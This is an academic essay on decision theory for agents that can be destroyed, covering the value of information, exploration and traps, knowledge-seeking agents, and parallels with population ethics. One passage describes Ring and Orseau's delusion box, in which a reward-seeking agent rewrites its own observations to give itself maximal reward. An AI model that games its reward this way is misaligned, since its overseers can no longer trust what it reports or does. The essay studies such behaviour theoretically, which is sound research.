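Information can change what an outcome is worth. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, you would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but not if you already know who the villain is. So you are better off choosing a book before anyone tells you the plot.

An agent may also doubt its own future reasoning. Neth imagines that Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She plans not to bet, but she thinks that if she sees the first toss, there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 per cent confident that the second will land the other way. She would then bet and lose 50 cents on average, so seeing the first toss lowers her expected winnings by ε/2. Her expected winnings fall even if she would in fact reason perfectly, because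 she isn't certain that she will.

Other counterexamples involve someone who predicts your choice. Suppose a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she expects you to take if you have no evidence about where the money is. If you trust her prediction completely, you can be sure of getting the dollar. A note that names the right box with 90 per cent reliability would change your choice and lower your expected winnings to 90 cents.

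Information can also be a problem for agents that use a set of probability distributions, such as AIXI when its missing probability is interpreted as ignorance. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that maximises its lowest expected value across the set. Free information cannot lower this guaranteed value if the agent can plan to ignore what it learns, but it can if the agent has to act on the information.

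For an agent that can die, the most important assumption is that the experiment leaves the world unchanged. Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need it, Costello says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test was accurate but used up the match, and a dangerous test can similarly destroy the agent.

### Two doors

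Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. One hides a utility of 10 and the other a utility of 0, and each door is equally likely to hide the 10. Opening a door at random is worth 5. The agent can inspect the doors first to find out where the 10 is, but inspection kills it with probability q. If destruction has utility d, inspecting first is worth

(1 − q) · 10 + q · d

This is more than 5 when q is below 5/(10 − d). If d is 0, the agent should inspect whenever its chance of dying is below one half. If d is −90, the chance has to be below one twentieth.

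Knowledge raises the value of the choice from 5 to 10, a gain of 5. The danger reduces expected utility by q · (10 − d), the chance of dying times the utility the agent would lose by dying. The agent inspects if this reduction is less than 5.

Under the expected-total rule, missing stages count as 0, but the agent can still lose much more than the contents of a door. Suppose its later stages will be worth 90 in total whichever door it opens. The doors are then worth 100 and 90, and the limit on q falls to 5/100, or one twentieth again. A good future therefore lowers the limit, as a terrible death does. Moving the zero point also changes the limit.

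An agent that follows the survivor-conditional rule compares 10 with 5 and ignores the danger, so it inspects at any q below one. It would do so even if inspection pointed to the right door only 51 per cent of the time, because survivors would then get 5.1 on average. An agent that followed the expected-total rule with d at 0 would accept a risk of at most about 2 per cent for the same information.

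An agent that follows the survivor-conditional rule can refuse safe, free information that would save its life. Suppose a scout offers to tell the agent in the two-road example, before it chooses, whether the danger on the risky road will strike. If the road is clear, the agent takes it and gets 30. If the danger will strike, the risky road has no surviving histories, so the agent takes the safe road and gets 20. With the scout's report, the agent always survives and gets 25 on average. But without the report it would take the risky road, which it values at 30, so it prefers not to hear what the scout knows.

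| Rule | Value without the scout | Value with the scout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-total rule | 20 | 25 |
| Expected-average rule | 3 | 3 |
| Pooled-average rule | 3 | 3 |
| Survivor-conditional rule | 30 | 25 |
| Unweighted branch sum | 30 | 50 |
| Whole-history utility, with the safe road at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The scout has no value to an agent that averages, because the agent takes the risky road even when it knows it will die after one stage. The unweighted branch sum rises by 20, but it would also rise if the scout reported something useless, just as it rose with the irrelevant coin.

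Good's theorem covers the expected-total rule, the expected-average rule and whole-history utility, because all three are ordinary expected utilities. Agents that use them value information only for the choices it improves, and they account separately for any danger in getting it. The theorem does not cover the pooled-average rule. The scout does no harm in this case, but in the earlier example where a coin toss led either to ten stages of 0 or to a choice between lives, learning the result before choosing lowered the pooled average from 1 to 0.27.

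### Exploring forever

An agent in an unfamiliar world must repeatedly decide whether to try something new. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that explores enough to meet a common standard of success, asymptotic optimality, will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated.

The standard is strong asymptotic optimality. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve after history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate,

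V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history gets longer, with probability 1

The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there. This standard is much weaker than requiring the agent to do as well as was possible from the beginning.

The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. In the agent's actual world, the value of its policy must not approach 1, which would mean near-perfect rewards from then on. The agent may still receive the highest reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive it nearly all the time.

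Given these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent no longer keeps returning to any recognisable situation where a fixed plan would have at least some fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

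To see why, suppose the agent stops pulling a certain lever. Its observations also fit a world identical to its own except that the next pull brings the highest reward forever. The best policy in that world has a value of 1. The agent gets the same percepts there as in its own world, so it never pulls the lever and its value does not approach 1, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore pull the lever infinitely often.

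The same argument applies to any finite plan that a computer could carry out, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Some of these plans may be deadly. If each attempt at a plan has a 1 per cent chance of killing the agent, the agent has about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts and no chance of surviving unlimited attempts. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap only has to vanish on average over time. That result covers dangers that the agent can reach in a steady share of its steps.

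"Incapacitated" is a strong word for some of the cases it covers, such as an agent that has reached a completely safe place and so can no longer get itself killed. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a huge amount of ability to be that safe, since even a pen gives a person the means to die. The reply is convincing for our world, but less so for worlds where an agent could remove every danger and keep its other abilities. Under the theorem, the agent's death could also be very far in the future.

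Even so, the result is a good reason not to design agents to be asymptotically optimal. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never rule it out and might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would eventually have to jump to find out.

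An agent that maximises expected utility does not have to keep exploring. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 once at the start, and returning to action 0 if it fails, has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent gets nothing from action 1 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

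If action 1 starts to give reward at step 5,000, the agent will never find out, and will receive half of what it could have had. AIXI can stop exploring for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable given the consequences of exploring forever. Stopping does not make AIXI safe, since an agent that keeps surviving a danger comes to underestimate it.

### Exploring with a mentor

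Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. At each step, Mentee either hands control to the mentor or takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. If it discounts the distant future steadily enough, the chance of handing over eventually falls to zero, and Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would.

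Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with sources of reward and permanent traps. Each square had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in only about 7 per cent of its steps.

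The guarantee compares Mentee with what the mentor would achieve from Mentee's current position. It therefore still holds if Mentee walks into a trap while pursuing reward, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and only if the mentor is trustworthy.

A designer can also limit the danger by penalising risk, letting the agent explore in a simulation, or allowing only actions that it can probably undo. Vanessa Kosoy's agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen its mentor do so, but her result requires a world with finitely many, fully observable states. A mentor could also block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this to Mentee if the mentor can recognise the danger. In a complex world, however, a mentor may avoid a deadly sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and fail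 to recognise the danger when the agent tries it.

### Agents that value knowledge for itself

In Good's theorem, information is only a means to better choices. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes an agent whose whole aim is to explore its world. The agent predicts and plans as AIXI does, but gets its utility from what it learns instead of from rewards.

Three versions differ in how they measure learning. In the formulas below, e is a percept, ν is an environment and w(ν) is the agent's current belief in ν. ξ(e) is the agent's probability of e, averaged over all the environments it considers.

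| Agent | Utility of a percept | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) | −Σ ξ(e)² |
| Shannon | −log ξ(e) | −Σ ξ(e) · log ξ(e) |
| KL | Entropy of the agent's beliefs before e, minus their entropy after e | Σ w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ) |

KL(ν‖ξ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ ν(e) · log(ν(e)/ξ(e)), which measures how much ν's predictions differ from the agent's average prediction. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives this form of the expected information gain.

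The Square and Shannon agents seek percepts they consider unlikely, while the KL agent seeks percepts that will change its beliefs about the environment. Suppose an agent can toss a coin it knows is fair or press a switch that always turns on the same light, which it thinks is equally likely to be red or green. The coin and the switch both have an entropy of one bit, so the Shannon agent values them equally at first. After one press, it knows the colour and gains nothing from pressing again, but it still values each coin toss at one bit. The KL agent also gains one bit from the first press, but it gains nothing from the coin, because the coin is fair in every environment it considers.

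*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the Shannon agent does badly in stochastic environments because noise distracts it. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), the Square and Shannon agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments, and the KL agent is asymptotically optimal in general, each by its own measure of utility. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that the KL agent learns to predict the effects of actions it does not take, does not treat noise as information, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

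A knowledge seeker has a reason to avoid traps, because there is nothing more to learn inside them. This presumably protects it only from traps it has some reason to expect. Two of the asymptotically optimal agents in Cohen and colleagues' experiment also explored by seeking information, but still fell into traps. They were more exposed because they also had to meet the optimality standard for rewards.

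The missing probability in AIXI's predictions causes a further problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that unless the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, knowledge-seeking agents can fail to seek knowledge even in deterministic environments. Suppose an agent considers two equally likely environments, and after a certain action one prints a percept and the other prints nothing. Learning which environment is real would normally be worth one bit, but the formulas give only half a bit because the environment that prints nothing adds nothing to the sum. Half a bit is the right value if printing nothing means the agent dies, since it then has only a 50% chance of surviving to learn the answer. The value is too low if printing nothing means only that a program has run out of predictions.

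In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider how death affects an agent's curiosity. Their knowledge seeker has the utility u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments consistent with history h. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and tries to rule out as many environments as possible by then. Ring and Orseau let each agent rewrite its own observations with a "delusion box". They also let the environment overwrite the agent's code, which can leave the agent unable to pursue its goal.

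A reward-seeking agent uses the box to give itself the highest reward at every step. After that, it only needs to keep its code intact, so it behaves like an agent that aims only to survive. Such an agent stops exploring in some environments. The knowledge seeker does not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. The possibility of death makes it only "somewhat more timorous". Ring and Orseau support these claims mostly with informal arguments, not full proofs.

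How timid it should be depends on how much it still has to learn. Suppose an agent expects to gain B bits over the rest of its life. A further test would give it one more bit, but kills it with probability q before it sees the result. If it adds up its information over its lifetime, the test is worth taking when

(1 − q) · (1 + B) > B, or q < 1/(1 + B)

The agent accepts a risk of up to 10 per cent if B is 9, and up to about 91 per cent if B is 0.1. An agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn, so B eventually shrinks towards zero. A pure knowledge seeker therefore accepts greater risks as it learns, and would accept almost certain death to learn the last fact left to discover.

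### Being right over a life of unknown length

Good's theorem assumes that the agent will conditionalise, meaning that its new probabilities will be its old ones conditional on what it has learned. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace defend this way of updating by arguing that it maximises the expected accuracy of the agent's beliefs. Their argument covers only the agent's next beliefs, but *Aggregating utility across time* points out that if their accuracy matters, the accuracy of later beliefs should matter too. We then have to add up accuracy over a life whose length may be uncertain.

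In the essay's coin case, heads means an early death and tails means a long life, here of n stages. Let x be your confidence in heads when you wake up. After heads, you hold a belief for one stage, with a squared error of (1 − x)². After tails, your squared error is x² at every stage until you learn the truth.

If you never learn it, the expected total inaccuracy is

½ · (1 − x)² + ½ · n · x²

This is lowest when 1 − x = n · x, which gives x = 1/(n + 1). If your survival reveals the truth after one stage, the error of x² occurs only once. The expected average inaccuracy is then

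½ · (1 − x)² + ½ · x²/n

This is lowest at x = n/(n + 1). For a life of 10,000 days, minimising the total makes you almost certain of tails, while minimising the average makes you almost certain of heads, even though the coin is fair.

| Measure to minimise | You never learn the truth | Survival soon reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total inaccuracy | 1/(n + 1) | 1/2 |
| Expected average inaccuracy | 1/2 | n/(n + 1) |

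Each measure gives the right answer in the case where the other fails. The survivor-conditional rule gives 0 in both cases because it leaves out the error you make if you die.

Giving up separability solves such problems for choices but apparently not for beliefs. An agent may prefer one life to another for almost any reason, and nothing outside its preferences makes the ranking wrong. But the right degree of belief that a fair coin will land heads is 1/2, however long you might live and whatever you might learn later. A measure of accuracy for whole lives would have to give that answer every time. If we chose a measure because it did, it would not explain why 1/2 is right.

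It may help to separate what you believe from what you would write down. Suppose you had to write down one number for x and were penalised by its squared error at every stage of your life. If you were never going to learn the truth, you should write 1/(n + 1), because a mistake after tails would add n times as much to your total penalty. You could do this while still believing that the coin was fair. You shouldn't form your beliefs by minimising total inaccuracy, even though it is a good way to choose which number to write.

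Counting only the accuracy of your next stage gives 1/2 in both cases, but this avoids the problem by ignoring the later stages for no clear reason. You could also deny that your future accuracy is a reason to believe anything now, just as making other people more accurate is no reason for you to adopt a belief. But then Greaves and Wallace's argument for conditionalising fails too. Good's theorem assumes conditionalising, so it would need another defence of that assumption, such as the argument that an agent that plans to update in any other way can be led into a series of bets that it is sure to lose.

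## Comparison with rules for populations of different size

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A policy that raises birth rates, for example, may lead to a larger population in which each person is slightly worse off. To judge it, we have to decide whether to add up people's utilities, average them or do something else. An agent that can be destroyed faces the same decision about the stages of its life.

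In the formulas below, u_i is person i's lifetime utility and n is the number of people who ever live. A neutral life has utility zero. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2003) defines a neutral life as one that is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences.

| Rule | How it ranks populations |
|---|---|
| Total | By Σ u_i |
| Average | By Σ u_i / n |
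| Critical level | By Σ (u_i − α), for a fixed α |
| Critical range | One population is better if it has the higher Σ (u_i − α) for every α in the range |

The critical level α is the lifetime utility at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If α is 0, the critical-level rule is the same as the total rule. The critical-range rule is for people who doubt that there is one correct level. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show that under some plausible conditions the critical levels must form an interval.

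The total rule ranks twenty people at 5 above ten people at 8, by 100 to 80, while the average rule ranks the ten higher, by 8 to 5. A critical level α of 3 also ranks the ten higher, by 50 to 40. The two populations tie when α is 2, so with a critical range from 1 to 3 neither is better.

### From people to stages and branches

We can replace the people in these rules with the stages of one life, or with the branches in which an agent survives.

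| Population rule | Applied to stages | Applied to surviving branches | What the branch version needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Expected-total rule | Unweighted branch sum | A definite number of branches |
| Average | Expected-average and pooled-average rules | Survivor-conditional rule | Branches that count by their probability |
| Critical level | Expected-total rule with c subtracted from every stage | Branch sum with α subtracted from each branch | A definite number of branches |
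| Critical range | No ranking if the choice depends on c within the range | No ranking if the choice depends on α within the range | A definite number of branches |

The constant c that moved the zero point in the expected-total rule is a critical level for stages. The agent choosing between the two roads switched to the risky one once c passed 7/9. The safe road is therefore better with a critical range from 0 to 1/2, but neither road is better with a range from 0 to 1, which includes values on both sides of 7/9.

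The formulas match, but a positive critical level means something different in each case. In population ethics, it means that a life can be good for the person who lives it and still make the world worse. It is hard to say the same about a stage, because the zero point is already the level at which the agent is indifferent to having the stage. An agent that subtracts 1 from every stage has therefore just moved its zero point.

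Stages also have a natural order, unlike people in a population. An agent may prefer an improving life to a declining one, even if both contain the same stages. The stage versions of these rules cannot represent that preference.

### Does expected utility support the average?

In *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Phil Goetz argues that anyone who maximises expected utility should probably be an average utilitarian. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between a certain utility of 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. An average utilitarian is similarly indifferent between giving two people 5 each and giving one 10 and the other 0. Goetz treats an agent's possible futures as a population of future selves, and argues that combining their utilities is the same kind of ethical decision as combining the utilities of different people. If von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are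 right for one, they are probably right for the other. Goetz concludes that we should either become average utilitarians or stop defining rationality as maximising expected utility.

Even if the analogy is sound, it does not favour the average over the total. Probabilities sum to one, so dividing an expected utility by the sum of the probabilities changes nothing. The total and the average can rank acts differently only if an act changes the denominator, as births and deaths do in a population. Among possible futures, an act changes the denominator only if the agent leaves out the futures in which it is dead. Averaging over the rest gives the survivor-conditional rule, which accepts the fatal roulette bet. If the agent instead includes the futures in which it is dead and counts them as 0, the denominator stays at one.

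A bigger problem is the independence condition. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai points out that, for populations, it would mean adding the same people to two groups never changes which group is better. Someone who cares about equality can reject this. For example, someone who wants the smallest gap between the best-off and the worst-off prefers a group with two people at 5 to a group with one person at 8 and one at 10. If a person at 10 joins each group, the gaps become 5 and 2, and the preference reverses.

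People in a population exist together, and one person's poverty is no less real because someone else is rich. The usual defence of independence, that a coin lands on only one side, therefore doesn't apply to populations. In Everett's interpretation, branches are more like a population because they all exist, but people in different branches still can't meet or share anything.

Another commenter replies that independence is just as questionable for a single agent, because it isn't obviously irrational to want less variation in one's outcomes. This is the same dispute as the one over Allais's lotteries. The reply helps Goetz, who claims that the conditions hold in both cases or in neither.

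The utility function may also already include a concern for fairness. Goetz imagines two friends in a nursing home, Betty and Veronica, who never remember who got the last balloon. You have one balloon to give away each day, and Veronica likes balloons slightly more. Giving her every balloon would maximize their total enjoyment, but you might want Betty to get the balloon one day in five.

You can want both women to get balloons and still maximise expected utility. You assign a higher utility to a history in which they both do, keep a count, and plan accordingly. Your utility function is then not the sum of Betty's and Veronica's utilities, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not require it to be. Goetz accepts that the theorem does not directly settle how to value a single outcome, so the argument depends entirely on the analogy between selves and people.

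### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave a better argument in 1955, which does not need the analogy. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) states his result that the Pareto principle leads to a utilitarian ranking if every individual and the person choosing for society have expected-utility preferences. In its weakest form, the Pareto principle requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. If the ranking is also impartial, the weights are equal.

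An example that Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, take from the economist Roger Myerson shows how the conditions work together. A fair coin decides what Ann and Bob get. In the first lottery, both get 1 on heads and both get 0 on tails. In the second, Bob gets 1 and Ann 0 on tails, and the other way round on heads. Each person has an even chance of 1 in either lottery, so both are indifferent, and society must be too. If W is society's utility, then

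½ · W(1, 1) + ½ · W(0, 0) = ½ · W(1, 0) + ½ · W(0, 1)

An impartial society values (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, so the value of each must lie halfway between those of (1, 1) and (0, 0). Society therefore cannot count an outcome as worse because it is unequal. Anyone who thinks the first lottery is better because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else must reject one of the conditions.

Blackorby and colleagues explain that the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen gave up the condition that society maximises expected utility because they thought it prevents society from considering whether a procedure is fair. Suppose only one of two people can have a kidney, and it would help either of them equally. An expected-utility maximiser who values both results equally has no reason to toss a coin instead of simply choosing one of the two people.

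The theorem also adds up whatever numbers represent people's choices between lotteries, and these numbers may not measure how well their lives go. Suppose you are indifferent between a life with well-being 25 and an even chance of 100 or 0. The square root of well-being could represent your choices, since 5 is halfway between 10 and 0. The theorem would then add up these square roots, while utilitarians usually mean the sum of well-being itself. Blackorby and colleagues therefore assume that the function measuring a person's well-being also represents their attitude to risk.

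*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) doubts a related assumption. It points out that Harsanyi's conditions require society to be exactly as averse to risk as its members, whereas people are normally more careful when acting for others than for themselves. This seems right about how people behave, but a society more careful than its members would sometimes reject a gamble that all of them wanted to take.

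The theorem does not rely much on continuity, which the possibility of living forever can violate. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) derives an expected total for finite populations without assuming continuity or that society can compare every pair of options. The utilities may then have to be arrays of numbers instead of single numbers.

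All these results concern a fixed set of people, so total and average utility give the same ranking. Harsanyi also had an argument that favours the average. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), he imagined people who do not know their position in society. They give each position the same probability and maximise expected utility. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for making the worst-off as well off as possible.

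If you are equally likely to be anyone in the population, your expected utility is the population's average, so you would choose ten people at utility 8 over twenty at utility 5. This assumes that you are certain to exist, as the survivor-conditional rule does. Suppose you are equally likely to be any of twenty possible people, and that not existing is worth 0. The smaller population then gives you an even chance of 8, worth 4, and the larger gives you 5 for certain. You would now choose the larger population, because your expected utility is proportional to the total.

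### When some people may never exist

To extend the theorem to populations of different sizes, Blackorby and colleagues need a way to compare prospects where someone exists in only some outcomes. They don't assign an expected utility to such a person, because they think it makes no sense to ask how good a prospect is for someone who might never exist.

Instead, they fill the gaps. In their example, person 1 has a utility of 10 in one state of the world and 20 in the other, while person 2 has 12 in the first state and doesn't exist in the second. Their extra condition is that some fixed level, never below zero, leaves every prospect equally good when we add a person at that level. Adding person 2 to the second state at this level gives a prospect in which both people are certain to exist, and the fixed-population theorem can rank it. The result is

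Σ p(s) · Σ (u_i − α), with the inner sum over everyone alive in state s

If we read people as stages, this is the expected-total rule with a constant subtracted from every stage.

Blackorby and colleagues also consider a weaker condition that lets the critical level depend on how many people already exist and how well off they are. They prove that it can depend only on the number of people. This rules out the expected-average rule, whose critical level is the current average because adding someone at that level leaves the average unchanged.

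The expected-average rule meets every condition in the proof except the one that forbids counting the addition of a miserable person as an improvement. The other conditions would allow a critical level that rises and falls with average utility. If average utility is negative enough, that level is negative too, so adding a miserable person can count as an improvement.

*Intertemporal Population Ethics*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995), lets people's lifespans and birth dates vary as well. It uses a condition called independence of the utilities of the dead and also arrives at critical-level rules, which can give priority to people who are badly off. A close parallel to this condition within one life lets an agent ignore the stages it has already lived. The averaging agent that stopped existing because its past had been so good could not ignore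 them.

Gustafsson and colleagues reach nearly the same result without assuming that anyone maximises expected utility. One of their conditions concerns people who are certain to exist:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7, no Ann |
| Option G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1, no Ann |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under F and of 1 or 9 under G, so G is better for him, and the condition requires us to choose it. But the expected average is higher under F (4) than under G (3), because Bob is alone when he gets 7 under F, which makes the average in that case 7. The pooled average is 3 under F and about 3.67 under G, so it favors G, as the condition requires.

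The pooled average breaks a different condition, which is that an option must be better overall if it is at least as good in every state and better in one. As in the earlier example with stages, it ranks one person at 3 above ten people at 2, but the ranking reverses when a coin toss could instead produce ten people at 0 whichever option is chosen.

With a few more conditions, only rules of this form remain:

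Σ p(s) · Σ [φ(u_i) − φ(c)]

Here c is the critical level and φ is any continuous function that rises with utility. If φ rises more slowly as utility increases, the rule gives priority to the worst-off.

Gustafsson and colleagues then apply the theorem to a single life of uncertain length. Bob becomes a stage that the agent is certain to reach, and Ann becomes a stage that it reaches only on heads. They suggest that a prudent agent should maximise its expected total, which would rule out risk aversion about how long it lives. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions also rule out caring about patterns, such as whether a life improves. An agent that values whole histories can therefore reject those conditions. The theorem also leaves c open, so it does not determine the agent's zero point.

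### A risk of extinction

The two averages can also disagree about whether to prevent human extinction. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, astronomers discover in 2100 that an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth. If nobody acts, a total of 10 billion people will have lived, with an average utility of 50. An expensive attempt to divert the asteroid has an even chance of success. If it works, 20 billion people will have lived, with an average utility of 40. If it fails, 10 billion will have lived, with an average utility of 35.

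The attempt is better on the critical-level rule if α is below 15. Both averages favour doing nothing. They come apart if we change the example so that people in the saved world have an average utility of 60:

| Rule | Do nothing | Try, if the saved world averages 40 | Try, if the saved world averages 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total, in billions | 500 | 575 | 775 |
| Expected average | 50 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
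| Pooled average | 50 | 38.3 | 51.7 |

In the last column, the expected average still favours doing nothing, but the pooled average favours the attempt. The pooled average gives the world where the attempt succeeds twice the weight of the world where it fails, because twice as many people live in it. Neither rule treats extinction as a loss in itself. In the original example, both favour letting the asteroid hit even if the attempt were certain to succeed, because 40 is less than 50.

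### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total rule is that it implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), this is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The long, barely tolerable life raises the same problem for a single agent.

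A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an argument for this conclusion that doesn't start by adding up utility. Suppose ten people have a utility of 10 each. Adding ten more people at 1 each doesn't seem to make things worse, since their lives are worth living. Twenty people at 6 each seems better than this mixed group, because the average is higher and everyone is equal, so it must also be better than the original ten at 10. By repeating these steps, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

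We can read the same numbers as stages of one life. In the population, the original ten people lose 4 each for the benefit of others, and they could reasonably complain that this is unfair. That complaint has much less force in one life, because the agent that gives up its excellent stages also gets the extra ones. Yet many people would still choose the short, excellent life, so unfairness can't be the only reason the conclusion seems repugnant.

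The problem is easier to avoid within one life than across a population. An agent can claim that adding ten stages at 1 makes its life worse, because a long anticlimax may spoil a life that had a good ending. It is much harder to see how adding a happy stranger on another continent could make anyone's life worse.

Nebel, in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, combines the one-person and many-person problems by adding risk. Suppose there are a hundred possible people:

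1. A lottery picks ten of them to live at 100, and the rest never exist.
2. The ten winners live at 100, and the other ninety live at 1.
3. All hundred live at 12.

The second option gives each person an extra 90 per cent chance of a life worth living. The third gives each of them 12 for certain, more than the expected 10.9 from the second. If each step is better for everyone, a hundred lives at 12 are better than ten at 100, and further steps of the same kind lead to the repugnant conclusion. Nebel argues that some solutions to Parfit's puzzle do not plausibly apply to this version.

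In *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, Francis (2023) identifies the most controversial premise as the claim that an extra chance of existing with a life worth living is better for a person. We might deny this because someone who never exists doesn't miss anything. For an agent that already exists, the corresponding claim is that an extra chance of reaching more good stages is better, which is much harder to deny. Rejecting the premise may not be enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Francis gives another argument for it that doesn't use the premise.

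*The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion* describes a series of trades in which people give up years of life to save others. Surely Alice should give up one year of her life to save the teenage Bob from a runaway trolley. Alice and Bob should then each give up a year to save Charlie, and so on, until a great many people have very short lives. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that saving a life is always worth a year of everyone else's. An agent that maximizes total years of life would stop much sooner, because if a hundred people each gave up a year to save someone with sixty years left, the total would fall by forty years.

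### Sadistic choices and terrible lives

A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, because lives below that level reduce the value of a population however many there are. But it can lead to the sadistic conclusion, that adding a few miserable people is sometimes better than adding many people whose lives are worth living. If the critical level α is 2, one person at −5 reduces the value by 7, while ten people at 1 reduce it by 10. The average rule can lead to the same kind of choice, as in the earlier case with one miserable stage or three tolerable ones.

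*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics* argues that this may be a less serious problem for critical-level rules than it appears. Someone who accepts a critical level of 2 already thinks that both additions make the world worse, and enough small losses can outweigh a large one. But this leaves open whether adding ten lives worth living is a loss at all.

The objection is weaker within one life, because an agent with one stage at −5 may have many good stages to make up for it, while the miserable person in the population has only a bad life. People often choose a short, unpleasant experience over a longer dull one, although they usually expect the unpleasant one to bring some benefit later.

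A critical range makes the sadistic choice optional. With a range from 0 to 2, adding the ten people at 1 is better if α is below 5/3, and adding the miserable person is better if α is above it, so neither addition is better overall. This improves on ranking the miserable person's addition higher, but many people would want a rule that clearly rejects that choice.

The average rule also has a problem with populations whose lives are all bad. As Goetz notes, quoting the Stanford Encyclopedia, it ranks millions of people in terrible suffering above one person who suffers slightly more. Within one life, averaging likewise ranks the long life at −10 above a single stage at −11. It makes little difference here that one agent has all the stages, because suffering within a life is easier to accept when the same agent gets something in return, and this agent gets only more suffering.

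### Are extra people or extra stages neutral?

Many people think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. This leads to a contradiction if "neither better nor worse" means "equally good". Adding someone at 5 and adding the same person at 10 would each be as good as adding nobody, and therefore as good as each other. But it is clearly better for the person to live at 10.

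A critical range from 0 to 10 avoids the contradiction. Adding a person at any level within the range is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as adding nobody, so we can still prefer the life at 10 to the life at 5.

The drawback is that neutral additions can cancel out real losses. Making an existing person worse off by 1 is bad. If we also add a new person at 5, the total change is 4 − α, which lies anywhere between 4 and −6. The combined change is therefore not worse than leaving things alone, even though the only person who would have existed anyway is worse off. Gustafsson and colleagues warn of a similar result for climate policy. Preventing a large rise in temperature would change who is born, so it could not count as an improvement under a rule that never compared different populations.

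An agent that has no preference between lives of different lengths treats extra stages much as some population rules treat extra people, as neither better nor worse in themselves. This may be useful in an AI system that its operators need to shut down, but it is less plausible as an account of what is good for the agent. Someone who is never born does not miss having a life, but an agent that expects ten good stages and gets only one already exists and has lost nine stages that it wanted.

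### Ending a life and not starting one

Most people think killing someone is much worse than not creating someone, even if the lost years would be equally good. Adding up utility does not distinguish the two. Suppose a hundred people could live for 100 years with a utility of 10 per year. Alternatively, they could all die painlessly after 50 years, and a hundred new people could live for the next 50 with the same yearly utility. The total is 100,000 either way.

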